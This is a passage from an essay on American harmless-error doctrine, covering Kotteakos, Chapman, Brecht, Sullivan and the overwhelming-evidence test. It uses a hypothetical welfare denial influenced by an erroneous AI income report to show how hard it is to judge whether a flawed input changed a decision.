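# Judging whether a flawed AI contribution changed a decision, and what harmless-error law shows about the difficulty

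## The question a harmless-error judgment asks

In American law, a harmless error is a mistake in a court proceeding that a reviewing court finds did not affect the outcome enough to undo it. For example, a trial judge may have let jurors hear inadmissible evidence or described the crime to them wrongly, and the appeal court agrees that the judge was wrong but leaves the verdict standing. Edwards (2024) points out in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors* that an error can do some harm and still count as harmless in law if the harm was minor.

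To reach that conclusion, judges have to compare the actual trial with a hypothetical one without the error. Anyone reviewing a decision with a fault in it has to make the same comparison. An auditor, for example, may have to say whether a bank would have refused a loan if the credit score had been right. The fault may also be in the output of an AI system, such as a score, summary or recommendation that an official read before deciding. American appeal judges have made this kind of judgment for about a century and publish their reasons, so outsiders can study how well they do it.

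### What an appeal court has to go on

A trial court hears witnesses and decides what happened. An appeal court checks whether the trial court's proceedings were fair and whether the judge applied the law correctly. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, appeal judges usually sit in panels of three, without a jury, and do not retry the case, take new evidence or hear witnesses. They work from the written trial record and both sides' briefs. The side that lost argues that the trial judge made a mistake. The other side, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Appeals*, may defend the ruling or argue that any mistake was too small to affect the outcome.

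The record is more useful when a judge decided the case alone than when a jury did. An appeal court can read the judge's opinion to see what the decision rested on (Criminal Law Practitioner, 2017). A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and Rule 606(b) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* bars jurors from testifying afterwards about "the effect of anything on that juror's or another juror's vote". Narrow exceptions allow jurors to report that outside information or pressure reached them, or that someone filled in the verdict form wrongly. A juror could therefore testify that a newspaper got into the jury room, but not that it changed her mind.

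Appeal judges have to work out how an error affected twelve jurors whom they may not question. Edwards describes the method as a thought experiment about a hypothetical trial. Griffin, in *Criminal Adjudication, Error Correction, and Hindsight Blind Spots*, writes that the legal standards depend on "what a judge imagines would have happened".

### Why the rule arose

For much of the nineteenth century, judges avoided the thought experiment by reversing almost every time they found an error. Fairfax (2009), in *A Fair Trial, Not a Perfect One*, traces the practice to an 1835 decision of the English Court of Exchequer, *Crease v. Barrett*. American courts adopted it, presumed that nearly any error had done damage, and often ordered a new trial without further inquiry. The English judges may never have intended this. According to Wetmore, in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity*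 (2026), they were trying to stop appeal courts from upholding judgments merely because they thought the result was right, and later judges turned the ruling into something close to automatic reversal.

Missouri produced some of the best-known results. Its constitution required every indictment to end with the words "against the peace and dignity of the State". In *State v. Campbell*, a 1908 rape case, the indictment lacked the word "the" before "State". The judges conceded that it was a small word but still held the indictment invalid. The Supreme Court of Missouri did the same in *State v. Skillman* (1908), setting aside a two-year sentence for a sexual offence against a girl of fifteen. Grimm, in *Developments in the Criminal Law of Missouri*, describes an 1853 assault case in which the defendant went free because the indictment called the victim "Mehlville" instead of Melvin.

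Such strictness once had a decent reason. Grimm explains that English judges seized on technical slips out of mercy, at a time when nearly every felony carried the death penalty and the accused could not testify. Even so, the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale complained that more offenders escaped through faults in indictments than through innocence. By 1900 there was largely no more need for this mercy, but the harm remained. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), Justice Wiley Rutledge of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a criminal trial in many places had become "a game for sowing reversible error in the record", which the lawyers then replayed at the retrial.

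Prominent lawyers, including former president William Howard Taft and the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, campaigned for a federal harmless-error statute, and Congress passed one in 1919. It directed federal courts to examine the entire record and disregard "technical errors, defects, or exceptions" that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights". The provision survives, without the word "technical", as section 2111 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, and covers both civil and criminal cases. Wetmore counts eighteen states with similar statutes by 1926.

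The statutes did less than their sponsors hoped, at least at first. Missouri's legislature had told its courts as early as 1855 to ignore any defect that did not prejudice the defendant's "substantial rights", and Grimm shows the same courts still throwing out indictments over phrasing in 1890. Federal and state judges went on reversing at a high rate for some twenty years after 1919. Part of the difficulty was that Congress had told judges to leave harmless mistakes alone without telling them how to recognise one. (For a few kinds of error, such as a biased judge, courts still reverse without asking about the effect.)

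### Three questions about one denied claim

The difficulty is easier to see in a case without a jury. A woman applies for a welfare benefit. An AI tool that compares claims with other records wrongly reports that she has undeclared income. Her file also shows that she missed an appointment. A caseworker reads the file and denies the claim. Months later someone discovers the mistake, and a reviewer has to decide what to do about the denial.

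The error here is easy to establish, since a bank statement can prove that the income did not exist. But the statement is not evidence of whether the error changed the caseworker's decision.

Whether the error influenced the decision-maker depends on what that person was thinking at the time. The caseworker may have based the denial on the income, or she may have seen the missed appointment first and read no further.

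The reviewer can judge whether the result was right from the benefit rules and the true facts about the claimant, without considering the caseworker. The denial was correct if one missed appointment ends a claim under the rules, and wrong if the rules allow two, whatever the caseworker was thinking.

Whether the error influenced the decision is a separate question from whether the result was correct. The caseworker may have relied entirely on the false income when the rules required a denial anyway, so the error influenced a correct result. Or she may have ignored the report and misread the appointment rule, so the result was wrong but the report's error had no effect on it.

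*Kotteakos* depended on the same distinction. The prosecution had charged a single conspiracy to obtain government-insured loans by false statements, but its evidence showed at least eight separate ones with only a loan broker in common. The government admitted the mismatch. The court of appeals upheld the convictions largely because guilt was so plain. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Rutledge wrote that the appeal judges' job was to consider "the impact of the thing done wrong on the minds of other men", rather than whether the jurors had been right or whether a new jury would convict. According to The Appeal's *Harmless error explained*, many courts still ask whether the untainted evidence would lead to a conviction in some future trial, when they should ask about the verdict that a real jury has already returned.

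The mistake is easy to make because the same evidence bears on both influence and correctness. If the rest of the file against the claimant is strong, the denial is more likely to have been right, and the caseworker would more likely have denied the claim without the false report. Rutledge accepted that an error may be harmless when other evidence is clear but decisive when the evidence is evenly balanced. A judge who is convinced of a defendant's guilt can therefore move from concluding that the verdict was right to concluding that the error did not influence it, and Rutledge warned that the difference was "easy to ignore when the sense of guilt comes strongly from the record". Lawyers distinguish an effect-based approach, in which the court considers whether the error influenced the decision actually made, from a guilt-based or correct-result approach, in which it considers whether the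 remaining evidence shows that the result was right. Wetmore claims that American courts began with the effect-based approach and have drifted towards the guilt-based one.

### Two outcomes, of which one is missing

Some notation helps keep the influence question separate. Y is the decision, with 1 for a denial and 0 for a grant. Y(error) is the decision the caseworker makes with the false report in front of her, and Y(no error) is the decision she would have made on the same claim without the error. The reviewer knows that Y(error) = 1. If Y(no error) = 0, the claimant was denied her benefit because of the error, and lawyers would call the error a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. If Y(no error) = 1, the claimant would have been denied anyway.

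No reviewer observes both values. Giving the caseworker a corrected file does not help much, because she now knows that she denied the claim, that the tool was wrong and that somebody has complained. Her new decision is a third outcome, made by someone better informed and possibly embarrassed, much as a retrial is a different event from the trial it replaces.

A statement about what would have happened had something been different is a counterfactual. Strassfeld (1992), in *If*, a study of such statements in law, observes that nobody can look one up the way they can look up the capital of Nebraska. But he also points out that people make some of these statements every day without objection, such as that a crystal glass would have shattered had someone dropped it. We accept that one easily because we have seen many glasses fall. Caseworkers are less predictable than falling glasses, but they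 have habits, and Strassfeld says courts rely on proof of habit, among other things. Suppose the office's files showed that this caseworker had denied 48 of the last 50 claims with a missed appointment and no other problem. That would be evidence that Y(no error) = 1, but because it concerns fifty other claims, it would give the reviewer only a probability.

The notation also leaves out the caseworker's reasoning. She might have considered only the false income, but would have denied the claim because of the appointment if that income had not been there. Both outcomes then equal 1, even though her actual reasoning rested entirely on the error. Whether a reviewer should call such an error harmless depends on whether the complaint is about the result or how she reached it.

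### Without the error, but with what instead?

To judge what would have happened without the error, we have to specify what the file would have contained in place of the false report. This error-free version of events is the baseline. To leave psychology out of the problem, suppose the caseworker is perfectly predictable. She forgives one missed appointment if something in the file confirms the claimant's stated income, and otherwise she denies the claim.

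| In place of the false report | What the caseworker sees | Her decision | Did the error change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI report at all | Income unconfirmed, one missed appointment | Denial | No |
| A correct AI report | Income confirmed, one missed appointment | Grant | Yes |
| The office's older matching program, which draws on the same faulty employer record | Undeclared income, one missed appointment | Denial | No |

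All of these answers are correct, so two reviewers who knew everything about the caseworker could still contradict each other, and interviewing her further would not settle their disagreement. Edwards makes this point about judges, who may tolerate the same amount of harm but disagree because they have different counterfactual conditions in mind.

Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem when estimating how much a given training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Their methods often rank the examples differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the calculations are exact, although the usual explanation is that the methods are approximations. In a simple classifier for small pictures of clothing, removing an example and retraining gave one ranking, and giving the example extra weight gave another.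 The paper distinguishes "specification mismatch", where two methods answer different questions, from "approximation error", where a method answers its own question badly. More evidence about the caseworker would reduce a reviewer's approximation error but could not fix a specification mismatch.

Courts seldom discuss the choice in these terms, but they make it constantly, and as a rule the baseline follows from what the judge should have done:

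- *Evidence removed.* In Christopher Tapp's murder case, an Idaho appeal court asked in 2001 whether the conviction could stand without statements that police had taken in breach of his right to counsel.
- *An instruction corrected.* Jurors must have some instructions, so the comparison is with proper ones; in James Tillman's case Connecticut's highest court held in 1991 that a mistake in the instructions about eyewitness identification, if there was one, would not have changed the verdict.
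- *Omitted evidence added.* The harmless-error rule in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* has long covered the wrongful exclusion of evidence, where the judges must imagine jurors who heard more than the real ones did.

In the first two cases the courts found the errors harmless, and DNA evidence later cleared both men.

The same reasoning works tolerably well for the benefits office. If the office had no right to use the tool, the comparison should be with a file that contains no AI report. If it could use the tool but owed the claimant accurate information, the comparison should be with a correct report. A comparison with the older matching program would instead show whether claimants are worse off since the office bought the new tool. A manager might well want to know that, but it is a poor answer to this claimant because it lets the office excuse one mistake by pointing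 to another it would have made instead.

Even the idea of "a correct report" is clear only when the tool supplies a single fact. If it had written a one-page summary of the file that left out a doctor's letter explaining the missed appointment, many accurate summaries could replace it. Some would open with the letter and others would mention it in the last line, and the caseworker might have granted the claim after reading one and denied it after reading another.

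## The Kotteakos and Chapman tests of an error's influence

No reviewer can observe what a decision-maker would have done without an error, so American courts have had to decide how sure judges must be that the error did no harm, and which side loses when they are unsure. The answer depends mostly on the kind of error. For ordinary errors, such as a breach of the rules of evidence, federal appeal judges apply the test that Justice Rutledge set out in *Kotteakos*. For constitutional errors, they apply the stricter test from *Chapman v. California*, a 1967 murder case. Both tests are effect-based, at least as the justices wrote them, meaning that judges start with the jury's verdict and try to work out how the error affected it.

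### One conspiracy or eight

Simon Brown, the president of a lumber company, was at the centre of all the conspiracies in *Kotteakos*. For a five per cent commission, he obtained government-insured home improvement loans for people who meant to spend the money on something else. One client claimed to be modernising his late father's house but wanted the money to open a law office. Prosecutors charged thirty-two people with a single conspiracy. Thirteen were still on trial when the jury retired, and it convicted seven, acquitted two and could not agree on four.

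Three of the seven took their case to the Supreme Court. The trial judge had told the jurors that they were dealing with one conspiracy and could not divide it up, and that once they found someone was a member, they could count against him what any other member had said or done. Both instructions were wrong, and a juror who followed them could hold the frauds of strangers against a man who had dealt only with Brown.

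Under Rutledge's test, the appeal judges consider the whole record "without stripping the erroneous action from the whole", and ask what the error meant to the jurors alongside everything else they heard. If the judges are sure that the error had no influence, or only a very slight one, the verdict stands. If they cannot say with "fair assurance" that it did not substantially sway the jury, they must reverse.

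The government wanted a simpler test. It argued that the evidence against each man would have been enough to convict him in a trial of his own, which amounts to removing whatever the error affected and checking whether the rest would support a conviction. Rutledge rejected this test because evidence can be enough for a jury to convict without being enough to have persuaded this one. Suppose the benefit rules permit a denial after one missed appointment but do not require it. Our claimant's missed appointment would then be enough to support the denial even if her caseworker had forgiven every missed appointment for ten years. Rutledge did accept that if the remaining evidence would not support a conviction, the error must have been harmful.

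The government also argued that the jurors' different treatment of the defendants suggested they were not confused. Rutledge was not persuaded, since the trial judge himself had been confused when he instructed them. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it highly probable that the error had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence in determining the jury's ...", and those words became the usual name for the test.

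Justice William Douglas dissented, and his argument is better than the government's. He argued that the jurors could not have placed any of the three men in the large conspiracy without first believing that he had conspired with Brown, which was a crime by itself. Douglas quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had written the decision under appeal. Hand wrote that the error could have harmed the men only if jurors would acquit a man of plotting with Brown alone but convict him of plotting with Brown and many others, an idea he called "incredible" and "nonsense."

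Unlike the sufficiency check, this argument is about influence, because it works backwards from the verdict to what the jurors must have believed. But it does not show why they believed it. Hand's court had noticed that evidence about the other frauds may have made Brown a more credible witness against these three defendants, but it did not think that possibility justified a reversal. If the evidence did make Brown more credible, the error was part of the reason the jurors held the belief on which Douglas relied.

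Rutledge also had to address an earlier counterfeiting case, *Berger v. United States*, in which the Court had excused nearly the same instruction. The evidence in *Berger* had shown two conspiracies among four people, while the evidence in *Kotteakos* showed at least eight conspiracies and the indictment named thirty-two defendants. He concluded that a mistake may be harmless in a small trial and harmful in a large one, so judges cannot sort errors into harmful and harmless kinds in advance. This flexibility makes results depend on who is judging, and Rutledge admitted that one judge may consider an error technical when another considers it substantial.

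### When the judges cannot tell

In *Kotteakos*, who must prove harm depends on the kind of error. Rutledge took this rule from a House committee's report on the 1919 statute. Someone who complains of a technical error must show that it affected his rights. But if the natural effect of an error is to prejudice a party, whoever wants to keep the verdict must justify keeping it. Rutledge declined to adopt a general presumption, and he said that a conviction cannot stand if the judges are left in "grave doubt" about the error's influence.

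In *O'Neal v. McAninch* (1995), the Supreme Court explained what "grave doubt" about an error's influence means in practice. A federal appeals court had held that a prisoner challenging his state conviction must establish that the error was prejudicial, so he lost whenever the judge could not decide. The Supreme Court disagreed, with three justices dissenting. It held that a judge is in grave doubt when the matter is so evenly balanced that he feels himself in "virtual equipoise", and that in such a case the prisoner wins.

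The working threshold in *Kotteakos* is the passage about fair assurance and grave doubt. The words "highly probable" could suggest a much more demanding one, under which a defendant had to show that harm was very likely, but the D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that reading. Rutledge was describing the strength of the case before him, and a weaker one might also have succeeded. The fair-assurance passage gives no clear answer to a judge who puts the chance of substantial influence at 30 per cent. She is some way from equipoise, but 70 per cent is a rather modest level of assurance that the error had no such influence.

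### From a can of paint to *Chapman*

The stricter test grew out of the Supreme Court's decision in *Fahy v. Connecticut* (1963). In 1960, a police officer in Norwalk stopped a car that was driving without lights about a block from a synagogue. He saw a can of black paint and a brush in the car but let the two men inside go. When he learned later that morning that someone had painted swastikas on the synagogue, he went to the driver's home and took the paint and brush from the car without a warrant. Connecticut's highest court held that the trial judge should have excluded them as evidence but called the error harmless, because the men had been seen nearby and had confessed.

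Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for five justices, asked whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that the paint and brush had contributed to the conviction, not whether the other evidence was sufficient. He found that the two objects were incriminating in themselves and also made the officer's account of the traffic stop more damaging. A second officer had measured the brush against the swastikas and testified that it fitted some of the lines. Warren could trace the objects' effect this closely partly because Fahy had given up his right to a jury, and the trial judge had written down his findings, including that the brush matched the markings.

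Justice John Marshall Harlan and three others dissented. Harlan thought the Connecticut judges had already applied a demanding test, because they had to find that leaving out the evidence could not have changed the outcome. He distinguished this from a sufficiency check, which a conviction can pass even though the judge may well have relied on the bad evidence and would have acquitted without it. So by 1963 the justices were considering three standards: whether the other evidence was enough to convict, whether the outcome was certain even without the error, and whether the error played any part in the outcome.

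Four years later, in *Chapman v. California* (1967), the Court extended Warren's wording to constitutional errors in general. Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale were appealing against their convictions for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither had testified. California's constitution then allowed prosecutors to comment on a defendant's silence, and this prosecutor did so throughout his argument. He told the jurors that only the defendants could say why Chapman had bought two pistols or how much money Teale had. The judge then told the jurors that they could draw unfavourable conclusions from the defendants' silence.

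Soon after the trial, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such comments are unconstitutional. The California Supreme Court accepted that the comments at Chapman and Teale's trial were unconstitutional, but upheld the convictions because it saw no "miscarriage of justice".

Chapman and Teale argued that any breach of a constitutional right should lead to a new trial. Justice Hugo Black disagreed, observing that all fifty states had harmless-error rules and that some constitutional errors are too small to matter. He also rejected California's rule, suggesting that its courts had perhaps overemphasized "overwhelming evidence". He placed the burden on whoever had benefited from the error, so the State must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error "did not contribute to the verdict obtained".

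Black saw little if any difference between this and the wording in *Fahy*, and logically he was right. If there is a reasonable possibility that the error contributed to the verdict, there is a reasonable doubt that it did not. But he made explicit that the State loses when the record doesn't settle the question. An appeal judge who applies *Chapman* identifies the error, considers how it might have affected the jurors' reasoning, and asks whether the State has ruled out every reasonable account of how it did. In *Chapman* itself, the State could not do this. Black described the case against the two defendants as reasonably strong, but thought that without the comments "honest, fair-minded jurors might very well have brought in not-guilty verdicts".

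Two justices doubted that anyone could apply the test well. Justice Potter Stewart agreed that the convictions should be reversed, but he would have made reversal automatic for this kind of comment by a prosecutor. Black's rule required the justices to work out, case by case, how far a prosecutor's remarks had influenced a jury, and Stewart thought they were "hardly qualified" to do it.

Harlan, dissenting again, compared *Chapman* with the rule that California's judges actually used, under which they reversed if a better result for the defendant was "reasonably probable" without the error. He called the difference between a probability and a possibility "essentially esoteric". He also noticed that judges would now apply different standards to the same piece of evidence depending on whether state law or the federal Constitution excluded it. This objection is hard to answer if the test is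 meant to measure influence, because jurors do not know which law should have kept the evidence out, and it persuades them just as much either way. Black had to justify the higher threshold by the Court's responsibility to protect federal rights, so it reflects the importance of the right and does not measure the error's influence.

### The verdict that the jury reached

Both tests can be misunderstood in a way that Justice Antonin Scalia tried to correct in the Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993). The defendant had been convicted of a murder committed during the robbery of a New Orleans bar, after the trial judge gave the jurors an unconstitutional definition of "reasonable doubt". Louisiana's highest court found the error harmless.

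Appeal judges applying *Chapman* must ask whether the guilty verdict in this trial was, in Scalia's words, "surely unattributable to the error", not whether a jury in an error-free trial would surely have convicted. In the notation used earlier, the question they must ask is about how the observed decision, Y(error), came about. The question about an error-free trial concerns Y(no error), which nobody observed.

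The two approaches give different answers if, as in the case described earlier, the caseworker considered only the false income but would have denied the claim anyway. A reviewer who asks what the caseworker would have decided without the error will call it harmless, but one who follows Scalia will not, because the actual denial was based on it.

Scalia preferred his question because of the constitutional right to a jury. A trial judge may not order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence. If appeal judges could uphold a conviction because some other jury would have reached it, they would be doing much the same thing on appeal. In *Sullivan*, the jurors had misunderstood the standard of proof, so they had never found the defendant guilty beyond a reasonable doubt and there was no such verdict to uphold. The Court therefore reversed without asking whether the error had affected the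 outcome.

A welfare claimant has no right to a jury, so this argument does not apply directly to her. She would need another reason to care how the office reached its decision, such as a rule entitling her to a decision based on accurate information. Without one, it is not obvious why an office should reopen a denial it was bound to make anyway.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined Scalia's opinion but cautioned that judges who apply the test always speculate to some extent about how jurors reached their verdict, since jurors usually give no reasons.

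### Why federal courts go easier on state convictions

A prisoner who has lost his appeals in the state courts can ask a federal court to decide whether his conviction violated the federal Constitution, a process called habeas corpus or collateral review. Until *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), the Supreme Court had assumed that *Chapman* applied in these cases too.

Todd Brecht shot his brother-in-law in Wisconsin and told the jury that the gun had gone off when he tripped. The prosecutor asked why he had never mentioned an accident before. That was a fair question about the hours after the shooting. But Brecht later received the standard warning, at a court hearing, that he could remain silent, and the Constitution forbids prosecutors to use a defendant's silence after that warning to discredit his story. The prosecutor did not distinguish between his silence before the warning and after it.

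The case is an unusually clear example of judges disagreeing about the same record. A Wisconsin appeal court found the error prejudicial. The state's supreme court found it harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, because the improper remarks filled less than two pages of a 900-page transcript. A federal district judge applied the same *Chapman* standard and disagreed. He thought the remarks, though few, were crucial because Brecht's defence depended on whether the jurors believed him. The federal court of appeals switched to *Kotteakos* and upheld the conviction, and so did the Supreme Court, by five votes to four. Both relied on the prosecutor's many other references to the earlier silence, all of them proper.

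Rehnquist gave several reasons for the looser test. State judges have already had the chance to apply *Chapman*, and are often better placed to judge how an error affected the trial. A retrial ordered by a federal court comes years later, when memories have faded and witnesses have moved away. States also have an interest in their convictions being final, and habeas corpus is meant as an extraordinary remedy for people who have suffered a grievous wrong.

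None of this concerns the error's effect on the jurors, which is the same whether a state or a federal judge reviews it. Only the consequences of undoing the verdict differ. The argument that a state court has already applied the strict test is also weaker than it looks. In *Fry v. Pliler* (2007), the Supreme Court held that federal judges must use the looser test even if no state court ever applied *Chapman*. A prisoner whose state court overlooked the error may therefore never get the strict test.

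### The thresholds side by side

Courts use another test, from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), for many errors that *Chapman* does not cover. *Strickland* deals with defence lawyers who did their job badly, and it requires the convicted person to show a "reasonable probability" that the outcome would have been different with competent help. Barry Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, treats this as the law's general definition of a fair trial and reports that courts apply it to a wide variety of claims. The test is explicitly about the outcome, whereas *Kotteakos* and *Chapman* are about the error's influence.

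| Test | Typical use | Who bears the burden | The decision falls if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kotteakos* | Ordinary errors, on appeal in federal courts | Depends on the error's natural effect | Judges lack fair assurance that the error did not substantially sway the verdict |
| *Brecht* | Constitutional errors in state trials, on habeas corpus | A prisoner must show actual prejudice, but since *O'Neal* he wins if the judge is in equipoise | The error had a substantial and injurious effect, or the judge is in grave doubt |
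| *Chapman* | Constitutional errors, on direct appeal | The prosecution | There is a reasonable doubt that the error contributed nothing |
| *Strickland* | Failures by defence lawyers | The convicted person | There is a reasonable probability of a different outcome |

### Two answers from one benefits file

Suppose the benefits office's software records what the caseworker did and when. At 10.02 she opened the claimant's attendance record. At 10.05 she drafted a letter denying the claim because of the missed appointment. At 10.09 she opened the AI tool's false report of undeclared income, and at 10.12 she sent the letter unchanged.

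A reviewer applying *Kotteakos* would probably let the denial stand. The caseworker had written down her reason before she knew about the income, so the reviewer can say with fair assurance that the report did not substantially sway her.

Under *Chapman* the office would have to prove that the report contributed nothing to the denial, and it probably could not. She had a draft, but she waited seven minutes before sending it, and may have been unsure whether one missed appointment was a good enough reason until the report reassured her. The timings don't rule that out. Most reviewers would set the denial aside, although they have the same file as reviewers applying *Kotteakos* and may believe the same things about what happened.

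The *Kotteakos* test concerns substantial influence, while the *Chapman* test concerns any contribution and requires much more certainty. Let S be the event that the report substantially swayed the caseworker, and C the event that it contributed at all. C occurs whenever S does, so P(C) is at least P(S).

Suppose the reviewer puts P(S) at 0.1 and P(C) at 0.3. Suppose also that a reasonable doubt is anything above 0.05 and grave doubt begins around 0.5. These thresholds are illustrative and don't come from the courts. The error is then harmless under *Kotteakos*, since 0.1 is well below 0.5, and harmful under *Chapman*, since 0.3 is well above 0.05.

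A reviewer with consistent beliefs who finds an error harmful under *Kotteakos* must also find it harmful under *Chapman*. If P(S) is 0.5 or more, P(C) must be too, and a probability that high is far more than a reasonable doubt. But one reviewer can find an error harmful under *Kotteakos* while another finds it harmless under *Chapman*, if the first believes the error had more effect.

In the earlier example, 48 of 50 similar claims were denied, so a reviewer with nothing else to go on might put the chance of a different outcome at about 4 per cent. That is hardly the reasonable probability that *Strickland* requires, so the denial would stand. A reviewer applying *Chapman* could accept that estimate and still set the denial aside, because a report can help settle a decision-maker's mind without changing her decision.

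*Kotteakos* and *Chapman* would give the same result if the timings were slightly different. The error would be harmless under both tests if the caseworker had sent the letter before she opened the report, and harmful under both if she had opened the report first and given the income as her main reason.

### Influence without a comparison?

Barry Edwards, whose framework for analysing trial errors was mentioned earlier, thinks nobody can answer Scalia's question in *Sullivan* as asked. He argues that judges cannot evaluate an error's effect without comparing the actual trial with a hypothetical one, although the Court has sometimes suggested that they should look only at the actual trial. He finds the problem most obvious when the jury never heard a piece of evidence because the defence lawyer overlooked it or the prosecutor behaved improperly. Jurors cannot have relied on evidence they never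 heard, so looking for their "actual reliance" would turn up nothing, however important the evidence was.

The *Chapman* opinion supports his view. Black defined the test as whether the error contributed to the verdict, but he explained the result by describing what fair-minded jurors might have done without the prosecutor's comments.

In *To Err Is Human, but Not Always Harmless* (1995), Harry Edwards, then chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, compared the effect-based approach to harmless error with the guilt-based one. He imagined a murder case with four witnesses against the suspect, a video recording, and a confession that police had obtained after beating him. Another jury might well convict on the other evidence alone. Following Roger Traynor, a judge who wrote a book on harmless error, Edwards argued that this doesn't matter if the confession influenced the jurors who actually sat, because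 the defendant then did not get the jury trial he was entitled to. An error can influence a decision even when the result would have been the same without it.

That answers only part of the objection. Barry Edwards is right that we cannot say something had an influence without some idea of how things would have gone otherwise, but we need not compare final decisions. He gives the example of an error that raises the share of jurors who favour a guilty verdict from 60 to 70 per cent. We learn of this influence by comparison, yet it does not tell us whether the verdict changed. He notes that a modest shift like this can matter a great deal in a close case, while a larger one may matter little in other cases.

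The same is true of the caseworker. Without the report, she might have hesitated longer or asked a colleague and still denied the claim. Whether the report contributed to her decision is therefore a meaningful question, but answering it requires comparing how she reasoned with how she would have reasoned without the report. Her notes and the software's timings are better evidence about that than about what she would have decided.

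If the tool's summary had instead left out the doctor's letter explaining the missed appointment, the caseworker's notes would contain no trace of the omission, because she would not have known that anything was missing. A reviewer could search the notes for signs of reliance, find none, and wrongly conclude that the summary did no harm. Barry Edwards's objection holds in full here, and the reviewer has to ask what the caseworker would have done if she had seen the letter.

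Harry Edwards, whose position was much like Rutledge's, had a more practical worry about it. He wrote that once judges consider the strength of the other evidence, as they must, they find it hard to avoid deciding the case on guilt. He had the impression that he and his colleagues found errors harmless almost automatically when the proof of guilt seemed strong. He welcomed *O'Neal* as a major shift towards Traynor's view, but doubted that it would change what the lower courts did, given their heavy caseloads and public anxiety about violent crime.

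## The overwhelming-evidence test

In *Chapman*, Justice Black warned appeal judges against giving too much weight to overwhelming evidence of guilt, but many now uphold convictions on that ground. They accept, or assume, that there was an error at trial, such as the jury hearing a confession it should not have heard. They set that evidence aside and weigh the rest. If the rest proves guilt so strongly that they cannot see a jury acquitting, they call the error harmless and the conviction stands.

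The overwhelming-evidence test begins by separating the error from the rest of the record, which Rutledge had told judges in *Kotteakos* not to do. It is still stricter than the sufficiency check he rejected. Evidence is sufficient if a reasonable jury could convict on it, so doubtful evidence often passes, but it is overwhelming only if a reasonable jury would almost certainly convict.

### Two confessions that added little

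The Supreme Court first upheld a conviction this way under *Chapman* two years after deciding that case. California had tried four men together for an attempted robbery in which a store employee died. Three of them, Rhone, Cooper and Bosby, were Black and had confessed. The fourth, Harrington, was white and had not. The jury heard all three confessions and was told to use each one only against the man who had made it. Harrington's lawyer could question Rhone, who testified, but Cooper and Bosby did not testify, so using their confessions breached Harrington's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him.

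In *Harrington v. California* (1969), Justice William Douglas set aside the two confessions and reviewed the remaining evidence. Harrington had admitted being at the scene, fleeing with the others, and later dyeing his hair black and shaving off his moustache. Several eyewitnesses placed him there, although two had first told police that all four robbers were Black. Rhone put him inside the store with a gun, which Harrington denied having. Cooper and Bosby said in their confessions that they had not seen "the white guy" with a gun, so on that point the confessions were less damaging than the evidence the jury properly heard. Douglas found the rest of the case "so overwhelming" that the error was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

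On those facts, the ruling is easy to defend as a finding about influence, because two men who said that Harrington was there cannot have added much when he had said so himself. But Harrington's side had argued that the conviction must be reversed if even one juror might have decided because of the confessions. Douglas replied that the justices did not know the jurors, so they had to use their own reading of the record to judge the probable effect on "the minds of an average jury" rather than on the twelve people who decided the case.

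Opponents of the test still often cite Justice William Brennan's dissent, as the law professor Daniel Epps does in *Brief for Professor Daniel Epps as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2021). Brennan thought the majority was quietly abandoning *Chapman*. He wanted judges to weigh "the character and quality of the tainted evidence" against the rest, not just consider how much other evidence there was. A confession that repeats what five witnesses have said may be trivial, or it may be the reason the jurors believed them.

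Douglas insisted that he was reaffirming *Chapman*, and he denied that tainted evidence is harmless whenever proper evidence covers the same ground. His disclaimer had little effect on later rulings, and the Court relied on overwhelming evidence again in *Milton v. Wainwright* (1972) and *United States v. Hasting* (1983).

### An element that nobody disputed

The U.S. Supreme Court has changed direction on harmless error. In *Yates v. Evatt* (1991), as Epps points out, it required proof that the jurors had actually rested their verdict on the untainted evidence, and Scalia's opinion in *Sullivan* followed two years later. But in *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Court upheld tax convictions although the jury had never decided one element of the crime.

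Ellis Neder, a Florida lawyer and property developer, had obtained millions of dollars in fraudulent bank loans and left more than $5 million off his tax returns. The tax crime required a false statement on a matter that was "material", which roughly means capable of influencing the tax authorities. The trial judge decided materiality himself and told the jurors they need not consider it. Neder's defence was that the money was not income because he meant to repay the loans. He did not argue that $5 million was too little to matter.

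Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for five justices, asked whether it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt that a rational jury would have convicted without the error. He answered yes, because the missing element was undisputed and the evidence for it was overwhelming. He conceded that part of the reasoning in *Sullivan* supported Neder, but thought that reasoning was inconsistent with the Court's other cases. He added that judges should not call such an error harmless if the defendant contested the element and produced enough evidence for a jury to find in his favour.

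Scalia (1999) and two other justices dissented from this part of *Neder v. United States*. In his view, taking an element of the crime away from the jury "can never be harmless", however obvious the answer. Rehnquist denied that the appeal judges were acting as a second jury, arguing that they only checked whether the record contained evidence that could rationally support the opposite finding.

### From the jurors' minds to the defendant's guilt

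Under *Chapman* the State must show that the error did not contribute to the actual jury's verdict. Douglas estimated the error's effect on an average jury, and Rehnquist considered what a rational jury would have done without the error. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upholds a conviction if it is firmly convinced that the evidence was so overwhelming that the jury "would have reached the same result without the tainted evidence".

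Each of these formulas sounds close to the one before. But a rational jury is hypothetical, so judges cannot observe or question it. It convicts when the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and acquits when it does not. To predict its verdict, judges have to decide for themselves whether the evidence proves guilt, so their prediction is hard to distinguish from a verdict of their own.

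The same thing can happen with our welfare claim. Suppose a reviewer removes the AI tool's false report of undeclared income. The attendance record still proves that the claimant missed an appointment, and she admits it. The rules permit a denial on that ground but do not require one. The reviewer has overwhelming evidence of a lawful reason to deny the claim, and might stop there.

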